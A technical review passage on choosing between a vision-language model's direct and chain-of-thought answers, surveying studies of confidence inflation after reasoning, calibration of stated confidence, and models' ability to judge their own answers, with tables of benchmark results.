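Welch and colleagues argue that the average Δs is about the same for right and wrong answers. On MathVista, they measured the probability of Qwen3-VL-8B's final answer at successive points in its reasoning, and found that this probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. If reasoning helped the model recognise right answers, Δs would be larger for right answers than for wrong ones.

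The length of the reasoning does not explain the effect. When correctness was controlled for, longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, probably because models write more about hard questions. But confidence rose with the number of times the reasoning mentioned the final answer, even among wrong answers.

The masking experiment is the strongest evidence. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning mentioned its final answer, masked each mention, and recalculated the probability of that answer. The answers stayed the same, and so did the accuracy, so this test also avoids the objection about harder errors. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

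| Ranking quality | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| MathVista, sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, perplexity | 0.513 | 0.100 | 0.184 | −0.050 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered about 94% of the ranking quality that sequence probability had lost, but on MathVista it recovered only about 21%. Masking a number can remove part of the calculation along with the conclusion, and random masking did clear damage on MathVista. The remaining text can also reveal the answer. For example, hiding "17" does little to hide the conclusion if "12 plus 5" is still visible.

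Welch and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer repeatedly in the same conversation on 200 MathVista questions. The probability of its answer was close to 1 after a single round and stayed there. If a system asks a model to reconsider and then reads its token probabilities, a high probability may therefore reflect repetition rather than certainty.

### The consequence for a selector

Welch and colleagues grouped MathVista questions by whether reasoning made the answer right, made it wrong or left its correctness unchanged, then checked whether confidence rose. Token-based confidence tended to rise in every group, including the one where reasoning made the answer wrong. They did not build a selector, but their results suggest that one comparing raw answer probabilities would usually return the chain-of-thought answer in that group, even though the direct answer is right.

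In the invented example from the first section, both answers are right on 50 of 100 questions, only the direct answer on 10, and only the chain-of-thought answer on 20. Suppose the chain-of-thought answer has the higher confidence on 85% of the 30 questions where only one answer is right, regardless of which one it is. The selector then gets 17 of the 20 right and 1.5 of the 10, for a total score of 68.5%, compared with 70% for always using chain-of-thought. Changing the 85% can't raise the score above 70%, because a preference unrelated to correctness can at best match the better mode.

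This does not necessarily refute selection by token probability. The prediction rejection ratio compares answers to different questions within one mode, whereas a selector compares two answers to the same question. Some of what makes a score noisy across questions, such as unusual wording, affects both answers and may partly cancel out. A score with a poor ratio could therefore still be decent at choosing between the two answers.

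Second, Welch and colleagues score only the tokens of the final answer. Jiang and colleagues define Corvid's score as an average over the whole response, so a few answer tokens with inflated confidence barely change it. The average also includes the tokens where the model settled on its answer, which may still show some of the uncertainty. That might help explain why Corvid's selection worked, though nobody has tested this.

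Text-only models show the same inflation. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU's more than 15,000 questions, once with a direct prompt and once with a step-by-step prompt. Every model gave its chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning. The increase was larger when the option was wrong, which is worse for a selector than a uniform increase.

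They also compared calibration on only the questions where both modes gave the same answer, so any change had to come from the confidence. Calibration error still rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. A selector has nothing to decide on these questions, but they show that the two modes use different confidence scales, since an answer that deserves the same confidence in both modes gets a higher number after reasoning.

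The probability a model gives its chain-of-thought answer still carries some information about whether the reasoning was correct. In one case, coherent but wrong reasoning led a model to an option with a probability of 94%, whereas correct reasoning typically gave over 99%. A selector that only compared the 94% with a direct answer's 80% would miss this difference. To use it, the selector would have to treat 94% as low for a chain-of-thought answer.

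### Confidence that the model states in words

A confidence score that the model states, such as "80%", doesn't come directly from the probability of the answer tokens, so it might avoid the inflation. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng et al., EMNLP 2025) tested how well such scores match accuracy. Models reasoned step by step, answered, and gave a confidence from 0% to 100%.

The table shows results on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

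| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 76.6% | 0.109 | 0.815 |
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.800 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.790 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.658 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | 45.2% | 0.433 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 38.7% | 0.492 | 0.560 |

Most models were badly overconfident. Xuan and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini were better calibrated, and suggest this is because these models can work with the image as part of their reasoning. That is hard to establish from two models by the same company. The researchers also found that most models' confidence did not fall enough when a problem became harder to see. When mathematical functions were drawn as plots instead of written as formulas, InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 61.4%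 and its calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.339.

Their MathVista results are less reliable. Every model they tested, including o3, scored between 40% and 52%, whereas Ahmadpour and colleagues measured nearly 70% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the grading rejected some correct answers, the models would look more overconfident than they were.

All the main prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the study can't show how reasoning changes stated confidence. Evidence from text tasks is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found better calibration in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, and linked it to behaviors such as backtracking and trying alternatives. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong no matter how deeply they reasoned. From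 low to high reasoning effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy.

For direct answers about images, token probabilities are usually better than stated scores at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose an option label and state a probability for each option, then compared the stated probabilities with those the models assigned to the labels. The table shows AUROC for two of the models.

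| | MMBench | MMStar | ConBench | ScienceQA | AI2D | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probability | 0.904 | 0.683 | 0.857 | 0.993 | 0.879 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stated | 0.459 | 0.439 | 0.359 | 0.692 | 0.570 | 0.720 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, token probability | 0.889 | 0.704 | 0.833 | 0.987 | 0.860 | 0.503 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, stated | 0.729 | 0.645 | 0.651 | 0.877 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

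Token probability does better than the stated score on five of the six sets. On MMMU-Pro, the hardest, it is close to chance and the stated score is clearly better. So a selector can't safely rely on the same kind of score for every type of question. Some of Qwen's stated scores rank answers worse than chance, perhaps partly because Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever a model didn't give one.

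*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) makes the same comparison for two open models of about 2 billion parameters, using degraded images. The models' internal probabilities reveal errors that their stated confidence does not.

### Stated scores that barely depend on the answer

Training can improve stated confidence considerably. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state separate confidence scores for what it sees (v) and how it reasons (r), then combines them using the harmonic mean, 2vr/(v + r). A score of 0.9 for reasoning and 0.3 for vision gives 0.45, so confident reasoning can't fully make up for a doubtful reading of the image. The trained model's confident mistakes still came most often from misperceiving something in the image.

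*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) examines whether such scores depend on the reasoning they are supposed to assess. It reports three tests on Qwen3-VL-4B and the VL-Calibration model trained from it, both of which state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

In the first, they replaced either the description of the image, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative, and kept everything else the same. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence scores before and after the change. On four sets of mathematics questions, replacing the answer left these probabilities almost unchanged in 58% to 72% of cases for the original model and 78% to 89% for the calibrated one. Replacing the reasoning had more effect, leaving them almost unchanged in 18% to 23% of cases for the original model and 34% to 48% for the calibrated one.

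In the second test, they blocked the model's access to its own reasoning. Confidence fell slightly as they blocked up to 75% of the text, then rose when they blocked all of it. The third test compared confidence just before and just after phrases in which the model expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The difference was at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one. Neither model's confidence consistently fell after these phrases.

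Yet calibration training had made the scores much better by the usual measures. Averaged over ten benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.432 to 0.116 and AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.764. This is probably because the model learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. That helps someone decide whether to trust a single answer, but it does little to help a selector choose between two answers to the same question. For example, if an answer to a counting question gets a score of 0.6 because counting is hard, "seven" and "nine" will both get about 0.6.

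This evidence is limited, partly because changing one part at a time produces odd combinations, such as reasoning that leads to seven followed by the answer nine. A selector would instead compare an answer that follows its own reasoning with one that has no reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues also compared correct responses with versions containing one deliberate error. The correct versions scored higher by an average of 0.059 for the original model and 0.053 for the calibrated one. Even differences this small would allow perfect selection if the right answer always scored higher, but the averages don't show how often the correct version did.

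### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to require the chain-of-thought answer's confidence to exceed the direct answer's by a fixed margin, as C2R's second threshold does for answers based on sub-questions. But the margin can't restore confidence's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones when reasoning has destroyed it.

A more flexible fix is to calibrate each mode separately. A developer would collect graded questions, fit one curve that turns direct confidence into a probability of being right and another that does the same for chain-of-thought confidence, and compare the two probabilities. Dang and colleagues tested a related method within a single mode. They used a logistic regression with non-negative weights to combine token probability, stated confidence, the agreement between them, and two measures of how concentrated the option probabilities are. Across six models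 on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, the combined score had lower calibration error than the better original score in all 18 comparisons. AUROC rose in nine and fell in nine, so the method made confidence more accurate as a probability but didn't rank the answers better overall.

Separate calibration should also use questions where the two answers differ, since those are the only ones where the selector has to choose. Suppose 100 direct answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. The chain-of-thought answer agrees with 80 of them, of which 78 are right, and disagrees with the other 20, of which only 12 are right. When the selector has to choose, the direct answer therefore has a 60% chance of being right. Fitting both calibration curves on only these questions requires many more graded examples.

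If chain-of-thought confidence carried no information, its curve would be flat. The selector would then keep the direct answer whenever that answer's calibrated confidence exceeded a fixed value, and could decide before generating any reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on text in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* The rule resembles the entropy-based routing of Tu, Ye and colleagues.

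With thresholds set on separate questions, the rule was about as accurate as always reasoning, and it used reasoning on 25% to 30% fewer questions. A perfect rule, which would use reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong, would have been 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate. No way of choosing between the two answers could do better than that, so the rule saved computation but gained almost none of the possible improvement in accuracy. The best confidence measure varied by model. Perplexity worked well for GPT-OSS-20B, while asking the model whether its answer was true worked best for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat choosing at random.

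Another option is to mask the answer in the reasoning and recalculate its probability, which takes only one extra pass through the model. This worked well on OK-VQA, but Welch and colleagues used it to rank chain-of-thought answers against one another and did not compare them with direct answers. It is less suitable for mathematics, where it recovered little, and for option letters, which can be hard to find reliably in ordinary text.

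Scoring both answers after the same prompt doesn't make their confidence comparable. If the model always picks its most probable option, the choice of prompt decides which answer scores higher, because the direct answer is the most probable one without the reasoning and the chain-of-thought answer is the most probable one after it.

On questions like those in MMMU-Pro, a selector could also use mean token entropy for direct answers and consistency for chain-of-thought answers, with calibration to put them on a common scale. On that benchmark, mean token entropy was the best measure for ranking Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers, with a ratio of 0.479, compared with 0.107 for consistency. After reasoning, consistency was the best measure, at 0.434, and mean token entropy fell to 0.376. None of these studies tests the combination. It would also need about ten chains of thought per question, and a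 system that has ten chains can return their most common answer instead. On MathVista, that vote scored 73.6%, compared with 70.4% for a single chain, so the selector would have to beat the vote to justify the extra step.

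## Can a model tell which of its own answers is right?

One way to compare two answers is by their confidence scores. Another is to have the model look at the image again and check which answer fits. Rechecking the image helps only if it is easier for the model than answering was.

Judging is easier for a model than answering only if it gets more questions right when it sees the candidate answers than when it doesn't. Suppose a model's two answers differ on 100 questions, and exactly one is right each time. A coin toss would pick the right answer on about 50, and always choosing the chain-of-thought answer would be right on 60, so a model that chooses correctly on 66 has some ability to judge. But suppose the same model would get 65 right if it answered the questions afresh, with the same amount of reasoning and without seeing either answer. Then seeing the two answers helped on only one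 more question, and the rest came from solving the problems again.

### Why checking could be easier

*Cascaded Self-Evaluation Augmented Training for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks for the cost of 4 kilograms of oval beads and 5 kilograms of star-shaped beads, using a table of prices. Both kinds cost $2 per kilogram, so the answer is $18. LLaVA-1.5 misread the price of the star-shaped beads as $3 and answered $23. A judge given both answers could choose between them by rereading that one price, without redoing the whole problem.

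There is some evidence that models identify objects more accurately when asked about a specific one. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. One description mentioned a wall clock that wasn't there, but when asked "Is there a clock in the image?", the model correctly answered no. The researchers asked it about every nonexistent object it had mentioned and deleted the ones it now said were absent. The share of descriptions with a nonexistent object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%.

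The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell only from 14.3% to 9.3%, so the model rejected a little over a third of its inventions and confirmed the rest. The test also covered only invented objects, so it couldn't measure how often the model would have rejected objects that were really there. A model that answered no to everything would have scored perfectly.

### Why the model may repeat its mistake

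In the bead example, LLaVA-1.5 also had to check its own reasoning, but it reported no mistakes and repeated its answer of $23. If a model misreads a price because its image encoder blurs the digit, rechecking the image with the same encoder may produce the same misreading.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that models often accept their own wrong answers. Six open models answered questions about five sets of medical images, then each judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

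To test whether this simply means that the models accept almost anything, Jin, Zhao and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without naming the source. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for all six models when the error was their own. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

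When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. When shown a similar image in place of the original, the judges still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones, so changing the image did not separate good verdicts from bad ones.

These figures probably overstate how hard the task is for a selector. Medical images are unusually hard for these models, and Jin, Zhao and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. Some of the wrong answers in their data are also to questions that a model would get wrong every time. On a split question, the model has already produced the right answer once, so it can at least sometimes get the information it needs from the image.

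### Asking about the detail that separates the answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues propose a method, MirageCheck, that uses a disagreement to decide what to look for. It applies to answers that the model has already accepted, and works in three steps:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the new answer differs, the model writes a neutral question about the visual detail that separates them.
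2. **Measure.** In a fresh conversation, the model gets only the image and the neutral question, and records what it sees.
3. **Bind.** The model gets this record and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the record supports. If it is not the original answer, the method withdraws the acceptance.

For the beads, the neutral question would be "What is the price per kilogram of star-shaped beads?" The question doesn't indicate which total depends on the price, so neither total can influence the model's reading of it.

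An early version of this check withdrew 2,809 wrong acceptances (23.9% of all wrong acceptances) and 1,064 right ones (12.1% of all right ones). About 73% of withdrawals were therefore correct, compared with about 57% if answers had been withdrawn at random, since about 57% of all accepted answers were wrong. Some of the difference may come from the disagreement itself, because the check ran only when the model's fresh answer differed from the original. The full method lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points more than the best alternative that hides the original answer.

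A selector could use nearly the same procedure. It already has two conflicting answers, so it can skip generating a fresh one in the first step and go straight to the neutral question. It then chooses between the two answers in the last step.

### Text models choosing among their own answers

Doubts about this kind of self-judgment first arose in research on text-only language models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers to each question and had the model choose the best one. They compared the chosen answer's score with the score of an answer picked at random from the same set. The tasks covered school mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

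In 54 of 56 experiments, models choosing among their own answers did not do significantly better than picking at random. The two significant gains were both on general knowledge, 3.2 points for the base version of LLaMA-2-70B and 2.1 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. On the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-4-turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, while the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. Stronger models tended to do slightly better.

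The gain from letting a model choose depends on both its judgment and how often the candidate answers differ in correctness, so a small gain does not necessarily mean poor judgment. With two candidates, a gain of one point over a random pick means that the model chose correctly on 70% of the questions where only one answer was right if those make up 5% of all questions, but on only 54% if they make up 25%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also gave a malformed choice the score of the worst candidate, which lowered the results a little.

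In one follow-up test, they replaced the wrong candidates with answers to other questions, or with numbers 100 times too large or too small. The models then chose much better, and on general knowledge they beat a random pick by a wide margin. The models could therefore follow the instructions and reject absurd answers. Their own mistakes were harder to reject, presumably because those mistakes were plausible enough for the models to produce.

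Later results are mixed. Toshniwal and colleagues found that a model that reasons at length before choosing can beat a majority vote, a harder baseline than a random pick. On factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers than at producing them, and other work on tasks where models generate answers better than they verify them.

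### Vision-language models choosing among their own answers

*Aha Moment Revisited* ran a similar test on images in 2025. It mainly tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning to reason, on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA170K and 1,000 questions from MathVista. Each model sampled four or eight answers to a question, then received all of them in one prompt and had to pick the best. The paper compared this choice with a majority vote, and also had the models choose without the image. The table gives accuracy with four samples.

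| Model | GeoQA, one answer | GeoQA, own choice | GeoQA, own choice without image | GeoQA, vote | MathVista, own choice | MathVista, own choice without image | MathVista, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 66.2 |
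| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 |

Across both datasets and both sample sizes, voting beat the model's own choice in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was R1-VL-7B on GeoQA, where the model's own choice was better by 0.3 points.

A majority vote can't decide between two answers, so a single answer is the more relevant baseline for a selector. On GeoQA, the two R1-VL models improved on that baseline, VL-Rethinker-7B stayed level, and both VLAA-Thinker models got worse. VLAA-Thinker-3B's drop from 44.2% to 27.5% is too large to come from poor selection alone, because even picking candidates at random should have scored close to a single answer. According to the paper, the VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing a response, so their results partly reflect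 a failure to follow the prompt.

*Aha Moment Revisited* also concludes that the models judge better without the image, which would mean that they barely use it when checking. Its results don't support this as a general claim. Removing the image raised accuracy in ten comparisons, lowered it in nine and left one unchanged. On average, accuracy rose by about 0.9 points on GeoQA and fell by about 0.7 on MathVista. Such small differences are still a bad sign, since a judge that used the image well should have been much less accurate without it. But the candidates' written reasoning may already have described the figure, which would let the judge find some errors from the text alone.

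The paper takes its title from "aha moments", passages where a model stops and corrects itself. GPT-4o searched the models' answers for these passages. In 2.7% of the cases where R1-VL-2B selected a wrong answer, one of its unselected answers contained both a self-correction and the right result. The figure was 19.5% for VL-Rethinker-7B, the better model.

*When to Rethink*, which shares an author with *Aha Moment Revisited*, reports the opposite ranking, with self-checking ahead of voting. Averaged over five sets of image questions, prompting the model to accept its answer or retry beat voting by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.2 for InternVL3-2B. However, voting was a weak baseline in this test, adding less than one point over a single answer, whereas Ahmadpour and colleagues found much larger gains for open models on MathVista. The self-checking models could also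 write new answers.

The cleanest comparison between judging and answering comes from *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested newer models on video. It had models choose among eight chain-of-thought answers to each of 1,837 six-option questions about short films, then had the same models answer the questions without seeing the candidates. Muse Spark 1.1, a 2026 reasoning model from Meta, scored 59.4% without the candidates and 60.3% when choosing among its own eight answers, a gain of only 0.9 points. A majority vote among the same answers scored about 59.5%.

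When Qwen3.5-27B judged its own answers, it also only matched the vote, scoring 58.95% against 58.90%. A perfect selector would have reached 78.8%. The model did better than random picks, which would have scored 55.6%, but it may have relied on the same information as the vote. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, it picked the most common candidate 95.1% of the time, which doesn't help with two differing answers because neither is more common.

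(Without the candidates, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 27.7%, about half of what its own chains of thought averaged. That suggests a problem with how the test obtained or read those answers, so the increase of about 29 points from showing it the candidates is not good evidence that it judges well.)

### Errors that judges miss

These results don't show which mistakes a judge overlooks. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* by planting errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good responses to 600 prompts with images, then made a version of each with one deliberate error. For example, "a dalmatian sitting on the grass" might become "a labrador sitting on the grass". Human annotators checked every edit.

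Four models then evaluated the responses. In single grading, the evaluator scored each version separately, and it missed the error if both got the same score. In side-by-side comparison, it saw both versions twice, once in each order, and missed the error if it failed to choose only the original. The table shows the share of errors that each evaluator missed. "With criteria" means the prompt listed aspects of quality to judge separately.

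| Errors missed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grading | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Single grading, with criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Side by side | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Side by side, with criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

Evaluators missed roughly half as many errors, or fewer, when they compared the versions side by side. When they graded one version at a time, the hardest errors to catch were wrong objects, attributes and positions, along with misread context. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made the evaluators worse at side-by-side comparison.

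The advantage of comparison may be smaller than it appears in the table. Annotators judged some edits harmless, and a good evaluator should have treated those pairs as equal. Yet by the same measure, the evaluators chose the original in 78% to 88% of them, about as often as when the edit introduced an error. Part of their apparent success may therefore come from preferring the original wording. Alternatively, some of these edits may have made the answers slightly worse, despite the annotators' judgment.

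In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied naturally occurring errors. They collected 1,645 chain-of-thought responses about images and had annotators mark each of the 5,604 steps as right or wrong and explain the errors. They then had 24 models critique the responses. The critique score combines how well a model finds wrong answers, finds wrong steps and explains the errors.

The models also revised the responses, using either the human critique or their own. The correction gain is the percentage of wrong answers they fixed minus the percentage of right answers they made wrong.

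| Model | Critique score | Correction gain, human critique | Correction gain, own critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.8 | 40.3 | −8.7 |

Human experts scored 86.5 on critique. Most of these models could correct an error once someone had pointed it out, but they were much worse at finding it. Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-1.6-7B made their answers worse overall when they revised them based on their own critiques.

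The models are now old. Most responses came from other models, so VISCO measures judging in general more than self-judgment. Its most useful result for a selector is that models critiqued perception less well than reasoning, while human experts found perception slightly easier. Even on reasoning tasks, perception caused 38% of the critique errors that Wu, Ding and colleagues reviewed and contributed to another 22%. A judge may therefore follow an argument correctly but miss that it starts from a wrong description of the image.

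### Training a model to check itself

Small models seem to need training to tell which of their own answers is right. Lv and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a method called Cas-SEAT. A somewhat stronger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, wrote chains of thought for a large set of visual maths problems. It then reviewed the chains that led to wrong answers, and Lv and colleagues kept the reviews that reached the right answer. LLaVA learned from both the chains and these reviews, with one short prompt for reasoning and another for evaluation. The table compares accuracy before and after the model evaluated its own answer.

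| LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on | MathVista, before | MathVista, after | MathVision, before | MathVision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28.5% | 35.3% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Answers | 31.6% | 34.9% | 17.4% | 17.8% |
| Chains of thought | 33.8% | 37.6% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Reasoning and evaluation in one prompt | 27.6% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Cas-SEAT | 33.9% | 45.0% | 17.1% | 27.6% |

After Cas-SEAT training, self-evaluation added 11.1 points on MathVista and 10.5 on MathVision, compared with 3.8 and 0.3 after training on chains of thought alone. The paper's headline gains of 19.68% and 55.57% are relative improvements over the best alternative, not percentage points. In the bead example, the trained model reread the price and corrected its answer to $18.

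The reviews came only from chains that were wrong, so the model may have learned to assume that there is a mistake. That would make it lose some right answers when it checks a single response, although the net effect here was clearly positive. On a split question one answer is wrong, so this assumption would do less harm, provided the model doesn't always look for the mistake in the chain of thought. Cas-SEAT also lets the model write a new answer, so its gains are larger than we could expect from a selector with the same ability.

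*When to Rethink* trains a model to judge its own answers. Its method, MOTIVE, has the model check an answer with five different prompts and averages the probabilities of "yes". Training rewards right answers and penalises the model when these probabilities don't match whether the answer was correct. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct decisions to accept or retry rose from 68.9% with ordinary self-checking to 77.5%, and average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 63.1%.

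It is unclear how much of this comes from learning to judge. The ablation includes versions of the three models trained only with the reward for right answers, but their scores are identical to the untrained models' on all five benchmarks. The table probably repeats the untrained results, since it is unlikely that the training had no effect at all.

### Biases when only one answer comes with reasoning

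Several known biases of model judges could affect a choice between a one-word answer and an answer with a written argument.

*Selecting or Solving?* tested judges for position bias by comparing how often they picked option A with how often A was right. On the video questions in EgoSchema, Phi-3.5-Vision picked A 4.4 percentage points too often when it saw 16 frames and 8.0 points too often when it saw 48. The gap was at most 1.4 points for the stronger judges. Phi-3.5-Vision showed the bias when it replied with a bare letter, but no significant bias when it used the requested "Answer:" format. Enforcing that format may therefore help, though the paper did not test this.

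On multiple-choice questions, swapping the two candidates and asking again may not be enough to control for order, because the question still lists its options in the same order. If the candidates are A and D, a judge that favours earlier options could still favour A, so the options have to be reordered as well.

**Length bias** is the least well measured of these biases. Khan and colleagues mention a preference for longer text as a known problem in text-only judges, but don't measure it in vision-language models. The closest result is a text-only test by Tu and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B accepted many more wrong answers when the reasoning was included. That test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the argument. To do so, an experimenter could show the judge the same chain of thought both in full and cut to one sentence, then count how often the verdict changes. A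 selector can limit the difference in length by prompting for a one-sentence reason for each answer.

**Fluent but unsupported reasoning.** In VISCO, every model marked fewer responses or steps as wrong than the annotators did. LLaVA-1.6-34B marked only 5.7% as wrong, although about 30% of the answers and 24% of the steps were. To counter this, Wu, Ding and colleagues propose LookBack, which turns each claim in the reasoning into a question and has the model answer it from the image. For example, if the chain of thought places a toilet directly behind a cat, the model answers "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" before it judges the step. LookBack raised GPT-4o's critique score from 52.2 to 57.7 and InternVL2-26B's score on perception tasks from 15.0 to 37.2.

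Asking more checking questions can lower accuracy. In *When to Rethink*, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote its own checking questions before accepting or rejecting an answer. Its accuracy on questions about tables was 53.7% with one checking question and 51.4% with three. LookBack may work better because its questions come from claims in the reasoning, so they are less likely to be irrelevant. LookBack can't do much for a one-word direct answer, which contains only one claim.

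A judge can also be too strict with the reasoning. Wu, Ding and colleagues planted an error in the middle of correct chains and found that models wrongly rejected later steps that didn't depend on it. Flawed reasoning can still end in a right answer. Of the 1,143 responses in VISCO with correct answers, 179 (about one in six) contained a mistake in their reasoning. A selector should therefore check whether a mistake changes the answer, instead of rejecting the chain-of-thought answer for any mistake.

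**Preference for the model's own text.** *Verification Mirage* gives the best measurement of this bias on images, with odds ratios of 2.32 to 8.53. The bias remained when Jin, Zhao and colleagues hid the source of each answer, so hiding the source is not a sufficient control. But both of a selector's candidates come from the same model, so a general preference for its own style should mostly cancel out.

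A judge's preference for the answer it would give at that moment may not cancel out. A judge that replies at once may tend to favour the direct answer, while one that reasons first may repeat the chain of thought and favour that answer. None of these studies tests this. A simple test would be to collect verdicts with and without reasoning on the same split questions. If the choice shifts toward the answer produced the same way as the verdict, the judge is partly repeating itself, and a neutral question about the disputed detail would be a better basis for the choice.
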